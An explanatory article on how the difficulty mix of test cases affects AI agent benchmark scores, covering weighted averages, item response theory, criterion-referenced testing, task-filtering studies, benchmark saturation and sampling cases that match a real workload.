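# How the mix of easy and hard test cases shapes what AI agent benchmarks measure

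## Why the same agent scores differently on different test sets

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold, that lets it take actions such as searching a database, running commands or issuing a refund. The scaffold supplies the tools, the standing instructions and often a retrieval system. The model makes one tool call after another until it submits a result. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) treat the agent as the pair of model and scaffold, so the same model in a new scaffold counts as a new agent.

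A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring agents. Each task, or test case, has starting conditions and a rule for success. In GSO, a software optimisation benchmark, the agent starts with a program to speed up and passes if its version still gives correct results and reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's rewrite. In a customer-service benchmark, the starting conditions might be an order record and a customer with a complaint, and the rule might be that the right refund ends up in the database.

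The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but the score can change if passes are counted by case instead. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, gives agents several attempts at each case. In their analysis, Ge and colleagues counted a case as passed when at least half of the attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeded on three out of five attempts at every case would have a pass rate of 60% by attempts and 100% by that rule.

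Developers commonly publish a single pass rate for a whole benchmark. Ge and colleagues object that agents fail different tasks in the same benchmark for different reasons, which a single number cannot show.

### A score is a weighted average

Suppose a designer sorts the test cases into strata, meaning groups of cases that she treats alike, such as easy, medium and hard. The overall score is then the sum, over the strata, of each stratum's share of the test set times the agent's pass rate in it:

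$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of cases in stratum $k$ and $p_k$ is the agent's pass rate there. A plain average over all cases uses the same formula, with the shares set by how many cases of each kind the designer happened to include, so the score depends on the designer's choices as well as the agent's performance.

Suppose agent A is very reliable on easy cases but poor on hard ones, while agent B makes more mistakes than A on easy cases but fewer on hard ones.

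| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score with shares 70/20/10 | Score with shares 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 10% | 82.3% | 42.8% |
| B | 90% | 65% | 30% | 79.0% | 52.5% |

A's score on the easier mix is 0.70 × 99 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 10 = 69.3 + 12 + 1 = 82.3. On the harder mix, A scores almost forty points lower even though its abilities are the same, and B scores higher than A.

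Both scores are correct. A firm whose requests look like the 70/20/10 mix would do better with A, because out of every hundred requests, B fails seven easy ones and A fails fewer than one. A research group with mostly hard problems would do better with B. Each score measures performance on a different mix of easy and hard cases, and when a leaderboard shows only one score, its publishers have chosen a mix without telling readers.

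Moving 12 of every 100 test cases from easy to hard is enough to change which agent scores higher. With medium cases held at 20% of the set, B overtakes A once hard cases make up more than about 21%.

If one agent has the higher pass rate in every stratum, it scores higher on any mix that both agents share. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only when each agent is better in at least one stratum, as A and B are. When the agents are scored on different benchmarks, an agent that is stronger in every stratum can still get the lower score if its benchmark has more hard cases.

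Educational testing researchers explained this long before AI agents existed. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) showed that the relation between a test score and the underlying ability depends on how difficult the items are and how strongly they correlate with one another, and warned that it is not simple.

*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven language-model benchmarks with 41,871 items in total, and notes that benchmarks meant to measure similar abilities often rank the same models differently. The difficulty mix is only one plausible cause of these disagreements. Benchmarks also differ in subject, format and grading, and the paper reports signs that models had seen many of the items in training.

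### Where a difficulty figure comes from

The formula needs strata, and strata need some way of deciding which cases are hard. Designers have five in common use.

The easiest way to rate difficulty is to have whoever writes a test case label it easy, medium or hard. The label is one person's guess about how other people or machines will do.

A designer can instead estimate difficulty by counting the steps in a correct solution, such as tool calls. The count is objective, though ten trivial steps may be easier than one difficult judgement.

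Human time is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, based its best-known measurement on human time.

To use the pass rate in a reference group, the designer has a stated group of agents or people attempt the case and takes the share who fail as its difficulty.

Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates each case's difficulty and each agent's ability together, from a table of which agents passed which cases. In its simplest form, an agent of ability $\theta$ passes a case of difficulty $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, so an agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher passes about 73% of the time.

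Estimates of difficulty from item response theory can agree with those based on human completion time. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Liu and colleagues that the first rises linearly with the logarithm of the second, so each doubling of the time adds about the same amount of difficulty. This is a trend across many tasks, and a single case can be much easier or harder than it predicts.

Trials are also expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, at $350 to $500. They therefore trained a model to predict a case's difficulty from only its problem statement, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. On all four coding benchmarks they tested, the model predicted passes and failures on unseen cases better than a baseline that gave each agent its average success rate. A designer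 could use such a model on draft cases that no agent has attempted, but it learned difficulty from the results of earlier agents.

### Difficult for whom

A case's difficulty always depends on which agents attempt it. If nine in ten of one year's agents fail a case and nine in ten of the next year's pass it, the case has gone from hard to easy even though its text is the same. Woodson makes this point about people in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*, writing that in classical test theory an item's difficulty statistics depend heavily on the sample of individuals who supplied the data.

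Zhou and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their models. They started with eight strong ones (including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, both now old) and added four weaker ones, because the strong models would have solved most items easily, making differences between the test sets hard to see.

Author labels, human completion times and step counts also measure difficulty relative to a reference group, but the group is left unstated. An author labels a task easy or hard with some imagined test-taker in mind. Completion time depends on the skill of the people being timed, and a database engineer and a new graduate will take different amounts of time on the same task. A step count reflects difficulty only for a test-taker who is about equally likely to fail at each step.

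Item response theory partly separates a test case's difficulty from the ability of the group attempting it, because it estimates the two as separate numbers, but it cannot supply an absolute scale. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with the chess rating system, treating every attempt as a match between an agent and a test case. An agent that passes gains points and the case loses them. An agent loses more points for failing an easy case than for failing a hard one. Adding a hundred points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between ratings. Whether a case rated 1,600 is hard therefore depends on the ratings of the agents and the other cases.

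Zhou and colleagues refitted their statistical model on random subsets of the items and got difficulties that correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. This suggests the estimates are stable across subsets of items, but the check used the same AI models throughout, so it doesn't show how much the difficulties would change with a different set of twelve.

### Difficulty and resistance

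For agents that deal with people, a single difficulty scale also combines how complex the task is with how cooperative the person is, and the two are worth separating. A simple refund request can come from an evasive customer, who wants her money back for a single unopened item well inside the return period but ignores the question about her order number, changes the subject and then complains about the delay. A complex request can come from a helpful customer, who is returning part of an order that involved two discounts and a gift card and supplies every figure as soon as the agent asks for it.

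Suppose agents pass two test cases 60% of the time each, one with an evasive customer and one with a helpful customer. A designer who sorts cases by pass rate will put them in the same stratum, but agents that fail the first have trouble with conversation, and agents that fail the second have trouble with the refund rules. Fixing one problem may not help with the other. If the real customers are mostly helpful and the test customers mostly evasive, the score will misstate how well an agent handles real customers, even though the difficulty mix matches.

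So each case needs one label for how hard the task is and another for how the person interacting with the agent behaves. In a cooperative case, the user states the request clearly and helps the agent finish it. In a resistant case, the user means no harm but is vague, impatient or distracted, or asks for something the agent cannot do. In an adversarial case, somebody is trying to make the agent fail or misbehave. Benchmarks usually have a second language model play the user, which creates other problems.

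The simplest item response models give each agent one ability number, on the assumption that whatever makes an agent good at one kind of case also makes it good at the others. Zhou and colleagues believe this assumption generally holds for language-model benchmarks. But the eleven benchmarks they analysed consist of questions with answers and short programming problems, and none includes a user who could resist, so their results only weakly support extending the assumption to refund desks.

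### What the test is for

Which mix is right depends on what somebody wants to learn, and there are three common purposes.

A leaderboard ranks agents, so its useful test cases are the ones on which agents score differently. A case that every agent passes adds the same amount to every score.

Before a firm hands over its customer service to an agent, it needs to predict how well the agent will handle its workload, meaning all the requests the agent will receive, at their real frequencies. The mix of cases in the test therefore has to match the mix in the workload. For a firm with a 70/20/10 workload, 82.3% predicts the share of requests A will complete, but 42.8% does not.

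A safety team that wants to know whether a persistent liar can get a refund without proof of purchase picks cases that are likely to break the agent. The team wants a list of failures, and one success for the liar in five hundred attempts may be enough to answer its question. The average score on cases picked this way is very weak evidence of how the agent performs in ordinary use.

Educators have long distinguished between ranking and predicting, which they call norm-referenced and criterion-referenced testing. In norm-referenced testing, a person's score is compared with other people's scores, while in criterion-referenced testing it is compared with a described body of skill or knowledge to show what the person can do.

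The distinction comes from the psychologist Robert Glaser. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a retrospective by the testing specialist James Popham for the American educators' association ASCD, describes how Glaser arrived at it. During the Second World War he tested bomber-crew trainees, and the military wanted the best applicants for a limited number of places. Comparing applicants worked well because their scores spread across the whole range. Later he worked on programmed instruction, in which students go through material in small steps and the writers revise it until nearly everybody learns. Because the teaching worked, nearly all the students scored close to the top, and the test could no longer be used to distinguish between them. Benchmark designers call this saturation.

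In a 1963 article, Glaser proposed that a score should give explicit information about "what the individual can or cannot do", regardless of how other people scored. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) quotes the article at length and finds the term "criterion-referenced" a year earlier, in a chapter Glaser wrote with David Klaus.

Popham describes a spelling test drawn from 250 hard words that a class has studied all year. A pupil who gets 90% right has probably mastered about 90% of the 250 words. The same pupil might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group did.

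The two readings call for different items. Someone who wants to rank pupils needs scores that spread, and so has good reason to drop a word that everybody can spell, but someone who wants to know how many of the 250 words a pupil can spell must keep it, because it is one of the 250. Glass quotes a 1971 definition by Harris and Stewart in which the second kind of test is a sample from a well-defined population of performances, used to estimate the proportion at which the student can succeed. Removing the easy items distorts that estimate. Without the easy cases in the 70/20/10 set above, A's score drops from 82.3% to 43.3%, even though the firm still wants the same work done.

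Ranking tools also work poorly on tests that aren't designed for ranking. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, credits Popham and Husek with pointing out in 1969 that much of traditional test theory did not work well on criterion-referenced tests.

The definitions of these terms never quite settled. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972), a paper for a meeting of American measurement specialists, criticizes the definitions in circulation for differing so much that the same test can be classified either way. Popham later argued in the ASCD article that the labels describe interpretations of results, never the tests themselves. For example, a school district can use one mathematics test to see which skills each pupil has mastered and, after collecting a few years of data, to compare pupils with their predecessors. Popham's view seems right, but the choice of items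 still determines which interpretation the results can support.

Much of the confusion arose because many people took the word "criterion" to mean a pass mark. Glass thought pass marks were arbitrary, and his best evidence is that items testing the same skill can differ widely in difficulty. A standard reading test used two items to check one very narrow skill, recognising the spelling "ir". Among second-grade pupils, 56% could pick out "firm" from "firm", "form" and "farm", while 88% could pick out "girl" from "goal", "girl" and "grill". An average pupil would get between five and six right on ten items like "firm", and nearly nine on ten like "girl". If the pass mark were eight out of ten, she would fail the first test and pass the second, even though both test the same skill.

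An agent's pass mark has the same weakness. If an agent needs 80% to go into service, A qualifies on the 70/20/10 mix but fails badly on the 20/30/50 mix, while B, at 79.0% and 52.5%, fails on both. Taking the mix from the real workload makes the result less arbitrary, but the firm still has to justify setting the mark at 80%. That depends on what a botched refund costs the firm, which the test doesn't measure.

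## Choosing cases that tell agents apart

Item response theory measures how much each case helps to rank agents, and the usual advice based on it is to pick cases of medium difficulty. This advice is mostly sound, but results from agent benchmarks in 2026 suggest that following it leaves out some of the best cases, and a set chosen this way goes out of date as agents improve.

### How much one case can reveal

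The simplest item response model assumes that all cases separate strong agents from weak ones equally well. A fuller version gives each case a second number besides its difficulty $b$, the discrimination $a$, and the pass probability becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the pass probability rises as an agent's ability passes the case's difficulty. When $a=1$, the model reduces to the simpler one, and agents one unit above and one unit below the difficulty pass 73% and 27% of the time. When $a=3$, they pass 95% and 5% of the time.

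The information that one attempt gives about an agent's ability is

$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Information adds up across cases, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. If discrimination is 1 throughout, a case that the agent passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information, while a case that it passes 99% of the time provides 0.0099, about 25 times less. A hundred cases of the first kind give a standard error of about 0.2 ability units, and a hundred of the second kind give an error of about 1. It would take about 2,500 of the easy cases to match the precision of the first hundred. Cases that the agent passes 1% of the time are just as uninformative as those it passes 99% of the time, because the formula is symmetric between passing and failing.

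The formula's value changes slowly near a pass probability of 50%. It is still 84% of the maximum at 30% or 70%, and falls to half the maximum only at about 15% or 85%.

Discrimination has a large effect because the formula squares it. A case with $a=2$ that the agent passes 90% of the time has a value of 0.36, while a case with $a=1$ that it passes 50% of the time has a value of 0.25. A designer who looks only at pass rates can't see this. The $p$ in the formula is also one agent's pass rate, but a designer usually knows only the rate for a group. A group rate of 50% could mean that every agent passes half the time, in which case the results don't separate the agents, or that half the agents always pass and the other half always fail.

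### Comparing two agents on the same cases

The same point holds without any model of ability. If two agents each attempt the same 100 cases once, only the cases where their results differ give evidence about which agent is better.

If two agents differ on 15 cases in a 100-case test and the first wins 10 to 5, the evidence that it is better is weak, because two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. If they differ on 45 cases in another 100-case test and the first wins 30 to 15, the ratio is still two to one, but equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The two tests cost about the same to run, but the second gives stronger evidence because the agents differ on more of its cases.

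*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it helps to compare agents case by case. In this benchmark from the games company Roblox, agents modify games inside the company's editor. The study ran 13 models on 84 core tasks, with 16 attempts at each. For a typical pair of models, the true gap must be at least 18.3 percentage points for a comparison of overall scores to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 9.2 points, because both models face the same tasks and the differences in difficulty cancel. The task-by-task comparison separated 34 of the 78 pairs of models (15 after correcting for the number of comparisons), while the overall scores separated none.

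### Keeping only the middle

If middling cases carry most of the information, a developer could save money by running only those. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this idea on eight benchmarks. One was Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. The other seven came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under standard conditions, and each had 13 to 38 agents in just two scaffolds. The data covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in total. Running one agent on the seven leaderboard benchmarks costs around $800.

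The filter keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among the agents already tested. The share of tasks removed ranged from 44% on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, to 70% on USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems. This range excludes SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which the method failed.

To test the smaller task sets, Ndzomga held some agents back, chose tasks using only the other agents' results, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking on the chosen tasks with the ranking on the full benchmark. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The held-back group was a single agent, a random fifth of the agents, all the agents in one scaffold, or the agents that had arrived later than the rest. Ndzomga also tested five rival selection rules with the same number of tasks.

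| Rule | Tasks it keeps | Mean rank correlation | Mean without SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range | Pass rates of 30–70% | 0.910 | 0.936 |
| Easiest | Highest pass rates | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Stratified | An even spread over ten difficulty bands | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Greedy | Added one by one, whichever best improves the prediction of full scores | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| Random | Any | 0.816 | 0.885 |
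| Hardest | Lowest pass rates | 0.638 | – |

The third column gives the means that Ndzomga reports. The paper has no SciCode figure for stratified selection, so the reported mean for that rule seems to leave out the benchmark that lowered the other rules' means. The last column averages the paper's separate figures for the other seven benchmarks. On those seven, random selection does slightly better than stratified selection, and the mid-range filter's lead over random selection shrinks from 0.094 to 0.051.

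That lead also varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the filter ties with the average random draw, at 0.980, and greedy selection beats both. On three more benchmarks its advantage over random is under 0.02. Nearly all of the gain comes from CoreBench Hard, TAU-bench Airline and Online Mind2Web, where it is between 0.08 and 0.12. On these three benchmarks, passing one task least predicts whether an agent will pass another. Almost any large subset will rank an agent correctly if its results are consistent from task to task, so the choice of tasks matters more when results are inconsistent.

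The results of random selection can also vary widely from draw to draw. The mean is taken over 100 draws, but a developer would make only one. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, single draws gave rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.96.

The easiest tasks come second because most of these benchmarks are hard, so even their easiest tasks are of medium difficulty. On CoreBench Hard, the easiest tasks and the mid-range tasks are the same set. On USACO, which has many easy tasks, the two sets overlap by only 14%, and the mid-range filter is clearly better, at 0.938 against 0.861. Ndzomga concludes that what a rule leaves out matters more than what it keeps, and that it should leave out the hardest tasks. When almost every agent fails a task, a rare pass may owe more to luck than to ability. Some of the hardest tasks may also be broken.

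### Why rankings outlast scores

A subset can rank agents correctly but predict their full-benchmark scores poorly. Ndzomga measured both ranking and score prediction, using the best selection rule for each benchmark. When one agent was held back at a time, the rank correlation was 0.95, and the subset explained 90% of the variation in full scores. When a whole scaffold was held back, the rank correlation fell only to 0.92, but the share of variation explained fell to 65%. On Online Mind2Web, score predictions for an unfamiliar scaffold were worse than guessing the average for every agent, though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

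Ndzomga explains that a ranking survives any change that moves all the agents in roughly the same way. An agent's full score can be written as $\alpha$ times its score on the subset, plus a constant $\beta$, plus some error. A new scaffold with better tools or more retries may change both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and score predictions that use the old values will then be wrong for every agent. But the order stays the same as long as $\alpha$ is positive and the errors are smaller than the gaps between agents.

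Ge and colleagues found independent evidence that scaffolds behave this way. They split each agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold, then added the two. On two coding benchmarks, the sum predicted the results of unseen pairings of model and scaffold almost as well as a statistical model fitted to those results. If two models have abilities of 0 and 1, they pass a case of difficulty 1 with probabilities of 27% and 50%. A scaffold worth one extra unit raises both probabilities by 23 points, to 50% and 73%, without changing the models' order.

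Ge and colleagues warn that the additive pattern could break down as developers train models together with their own specialised scaffolds, since a scaffold would then help one model much more than another. Ndzomga also acknowledges such pairings, and suggests that they are either too rare to matter or unable to lift a weak model past a much stronger one, though the data don't show which explanation is right.

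The filter works poorly on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fall between 30% and 70% and the rank correlation drops to 0.736. If each agent attempts each task once, four tasks allow only five different scores, far too few to order 24 agents. Random sets of four tasks did even worse, with an average correlation of 0.364. When fewer than a tenth of the tasks fall inside the band, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%, and dropping the method if that doesn't help.

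### What the filter does not establish

All of these correlations treat the full benchmark's ranking as correct. But that ranking depends on the mix of cases its designers chose, and the filter can only reproduce it. A set of only medium cases would mislead a firm with mostly easy requests. In the earlier example, such a set puts agent B ahead of agent A, even though A would serve the firm better. Some of the agreement also comes from how the filter works, because the tasks it keeps are part of the full benchmark, and the tasks it drops, which most agents pass or most agents fail, do less to change the order.

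The study is a single-author preprint, and its evidence on new scaffolds is limited despite the total of 33. On the leaderboard benchmarks, holding back a scaffold means choosing tasks with one scaffold and testing them on the other. Only Terminal-Bench has a real variety of scaffolds. However, Ndzomga says the 30–70% band was fixed before the analysis, and a later check of other bands gave sensible results. A band of 10–90% raised the rank correlation to about 0.98 but removed only 30% of the tasks, while a band of 45–55% removed 90% of them and gave lower and less stable correlations.

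Some evidence also suggests that harder tasks can be better for telling agents apart. In *TruthInsightBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 open-ended research tasks to four coding agents built on the same model, and a second language model graded the results out of 100. The agents' mean scores fell between 58.4 and 60.3, too close to separate them. On individual tasks, though, the best and worst agents were as much as 25.5 points apart, and the gaps tended to be wider on tasks with lower average scores.

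This is weak evidence against the filter. The correlation between a task's average score and the gap is −0.31, and a rank-based version (−0.23) is compatible with chance. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the gaps may be due to luck, and Yang and colleagues call the pattern descriptive. The "hard" tasks also had average scores of 51 to 55 out of 100, so they were very different from tasks that every agent fails. The study does suggest that the case against hard tasks depends partly on pass-or-fail grading. If four agents all fail a task, they all get zero under pass-or-fail grading, while partial credit can show that one of them got much further than the others.

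### Few cases discriminate clearly

Turkel and colleagues found a more serious problem for the filter when they fitted the statistical model with both difficulty and discrimination to their 84 game-editing tasks. Ten of the tasks could not help rank the AI models, because no model passed six of them on any attempt and every model passed the other four on every attempt. Of the other 74, only seven had a discrimination clearly above the benchmark's median.

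Six of those seven tasks fall outside the 30–70% band, with pass rates of 14%, 19%, 79%, 82%, 83% and 90%. The filter would have kept only the seventh, which models passed 67% of the time. Even among the 22 tasks closest to the middle of the difficulty scale, discrimination was almost unrelated to pass rate (a rank correlation of 0.12). Turkel and colleagues conclude that a designer can't make a task discriminating by aiming for a 50% pass rate.

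In their reading, each of the seven tasks has a requirement that the prompt implies but does not state. One prompt asks the agent to turn the lights on and off "based on time of day", which works only if the game has a day-night cycle. Another asks for a flashlight for every player who joins, and the flashlight has to contain an actual light. A third asks for players to bounce when they shoot the ground near their feet, and they must not bounce when they shoot a wall.

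This gives a designer a more concrete target than a pass rate, but the researchers noticed the pattern after the fact in seven tasks and have not yet tried it on new ones. It is also easy to overdo. The researchers had to drop another task because its checks demanded behaviour that the prompt had not made clear. A good agent can work out unstated requirements, such as that a flashlight should shine, but not ones that exist only in the grader's code.

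Thirteen models are very few for a fit of this kind, and Turkel and colleagues treat theirs as a diagnostic. The models come from four families, and about 79% of the variation in estimated ability lies between families, so a task that discriminates well may mostly separate one company's models from another's. The fit can also assign high discrimination to tasks that don't separate the models at all. All six tasks that no model passed were among the twelve with the highest estimated discrimination, because a steep curve fits uniform failure as well as a shallow one does. Anyone who ranks cases by discrimination should first remove those on which every agent got the same result.

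Even cases that separate agents may not rank them. The top five models on the benchmark scored between 50.6% and 51.7%, but they differed in which tasks they solved: 58 tasks were solved by at least one of the five, and only 27 by all five. When Turkel and colleagues simulated five identical models, these counts were typically 47 and 37. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.1 points apart overall, differ clearly on 17 tasks, but eight favour one model and nine the other, so adding more tasks with the same balance would not separate their overall scores.

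When the tasks are split by kind of work, the gap between the best and worst of the five grows to 5.0 points on tasks that require writing scripts and 12.5 points on tasks that require changing the game scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first of the thirteen at writing scripts and eighth at changing scenes, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranks fifth at writing scripts and first at changing scenes. A statistical model that gives each agent a single ability number can't represent these differences in ranking, and a designer who selects cases only for how well they fit that number will tend to discard the cases that reveal them.

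### Predicting difficulty before any agent runs

Every method so far needs results from earlier agents, and a new benchmark has none. Its designer would like to tell from the text of a draft case whether it will be too easy or too hard. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested how well this works on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, web navigation, mathematics and cybersecurity. They estimated each task's difficulty from the real results of 497 agents, then tried to predict it from the task description.

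One of the main signals the researchers use is a language model's uncertainty. One model writes out its reasoning about a task, then smaller models process the text to measure how uncertain their predictions of each next word are. The researchers base their prediction on long stretches of uncertainty, sudden jumps in it and disagreements between the smaller models, along with features such as the length and structure of the task. They estimate that this uses about 25 times fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than running ten attempts at each task.

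When the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, predicted and real difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.399. On a benchmark the predictor had never seen, the correlation fell to 0.225. Description length alone gave a correlation of about 0.10. The best of several alternative predictors reached 0.295 on unseen benchmarks, averaged over benchmarks that varied widely. Given two tasks from a new benchmark, that predictor picked the harder one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

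Results for coding look better, but they may overstate how well the predictor works. Ge and colleagues trained a predictor on three coding benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, getting an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gets 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer show that a poor predictor can also score well on this measure. In their data, assigning the same difficulty to every task still scores 0.715, because knowing which agents are strong is enough to guess many of the outcomes.

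The objection doesn't invalidate the coding results, because Ge and colleagues compared their predictor with a baseline that used only each model's average success rate. That baseline scored 0.571 and 0.637, so the task descriptions did improve the predictions on both benchmarks. The predictor still scored far below the roughly 0.91 achieved by a model fitted to the real results, and Ge and colleagues call the predictor's difficulty figures a coarse first estimate.

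In practice, predicted difficulty is useful for extending a benchmark that already has results. A designer with fifty tested cases and two hundred drafts can use it to decide which drafts to try first. For the first cases of a new benchmark, there is no good substitute for running some agents, though this need not be expensive. Ndzomga found that running five to ten agents on every task gives usable first pass rates, but about fifteen are needed before the choice of cases becomes stable.

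### The informative band moves

Cases chosen to separate today's agents become less useful as agents improve. A case with a discrimination of 1 whose difficulty matches today's best agent provides the maximum information, 0.25. Once the best agent is three units stronger, it passes that case 95% of the time, and the information falls to 0.045. A case three units harder provides only 0.045 today but will provide 0.25 for that stronger agent. Including some very hard cases therefore makes a benchmark less precise at ranking current agents but lets it rank their successors.

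The chosen tasks still rank agents well after small improvements in ability. On Terminal-Bench, 51 agents appeared in the three and a half months after launch, many with new scaffolds, and the mid-range filter still achieved a rank correlation of 0.975 on the later ones. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability could invalidate the chosen tasks much faster, and recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

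Another remedy is to choose cases separately for each agent. In adaptive testing, the software estimates the agent's ability after every attempt and picks the next case with the largest $p(1-p)$ at that estimate. Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 held-out agents, starting with an ability predicted from each agent's model and scaffold. This initial prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly selected tasks. By around forty tasks, the methods were about equally accurate, so adaptive selection mainly helps when tests are very short. It also needs cases that are hard enough for the agent, and a benchmark can run out of them quickly.

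The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, which replaced the original set in June 2026 after Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems across all levels of FrontierMath. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, about 29 were sound, and the best model at launch solved only two or three of the 50.

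Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. On 3 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness (the scaffold it supplies for the test) and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the first score as the one to compare with other models. In the standard harness, the environments can still separate the strongest agents, but in the second, no agent could score much higher than GPT-6 Astra.

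## Choosing cases that match the real workload

A firm that wants to know how an agent will handle its refund requests needs test cases that resemble those requests, even if the cases don't distinguish between agents. The most direct way to get them is to sample past requests at random. The best-known benchmarks of real work all depart from random sampling in some way, which is one reason their scores can be as far apart as 4% and 74%.

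### Sampling the work

The designer begins by writing down which requests the score should describe. "Customer service" is too vague to sample from, so the description needs to be specific enough that two people would usually agree on whether a given request belongs, such as "every refund request that reached us by chat or email last year."

Next she needs a list of those requests, such as the firm's log of support tickets. She has a computer pick 300 tickets at random and turns each one into a test case. Each case includes the order record as it stood when the customer wrote and a rule that defines the right outcome. She has to keep the dull and confusing tickets, because swapping them for neater examples would change the mix.

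A random sample reproduces the workload's difficulty mix without anyone rating difficulty. If 70% of the firm's requests are easy, about 70% of the sample will be easy, under any definition of "easy". With 300 cases, a score of 82.3% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Picking cases to cover every kind of request is different from matching the workload, though designers often call the result representative. Suppose a firm receives ten kinds of request, and one kind makes up 60% of the traffic. In a test with thirty cases of each kind, that kind makes up only 10% of the cases. The test can show which kinds the agent handles badly, but its average score doesn't predict what share of the firm's requests the agent will complete.

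The designer should also record what her list leaves out. A ticket log doesn't include customers who phoned or who gave up before writing, and last year's log has nothing about a product launched this spring. She may not be able to fill these gaps, but if she writes them down, readers will know which requests the score doesn't cover.

### Why an agent's own log is biased

Conversation logs from a deployed agent are a useful source of test cases because they show what real users ask for and how often they ask for it. But they underrepresent tasks that users need and the agent can't do, because users learn to stop asking for them.

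Suppose customers bring 800 simple requests and 200 complicated ones each month, and the agent completes 95% of the simple ones and 30% of the complicated ones, or 82% overall. After some bad experiences, three quarters of the customers with complicated requests phone instead. The log now has 800 simple requests and 50 complicated ones. The agent's pass rate on a faithful sample of the log is 91%, even though the agent hasn't improved and customers still need the same help.

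A test drawn from the same log also understates the value of a better agent. If a new agent completed 80% of complicated requests, the firm's customers would benefit greatly, but the agent's score would rise little because complicated requests are now only 6% of the test.

Logs can also overcount hard cases. A customer whose request fails may rephrase it and try three more times, so one hard problem appears as four hard requests. The designer can correct for this by counting problems instead of messages. But she can't recover requests that nobody sent, so it is safer to sample from work people did before they had the agent, or still do without it.

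OpenAI's researchers avoided usage data for a related reason when they built *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They call adoption rates and usage patterns lagging indicators of AI's economic effects, because a new technology can take years or decades to spread through an economy. They therefore based the test on the work of human professionals, including in fields where few people use AI yet.

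### Benchmarks and the labour market

In the largest comparison between agent benchmarks and human work, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the fields of work and general skills in O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities in each occupation. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

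The benchmark tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get very little attention even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Benchmarks are just as lopsided in the skills they test. Two narrow skills, getting information and working with computers, dominate, though Wang and colleagues estimate that they account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Benchmarks barely test dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers have favoured work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

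A task can belong to the right field without being realistic. Many benchmark tasks leave out context or steps found in the real work, and 27% of them need only one skill.

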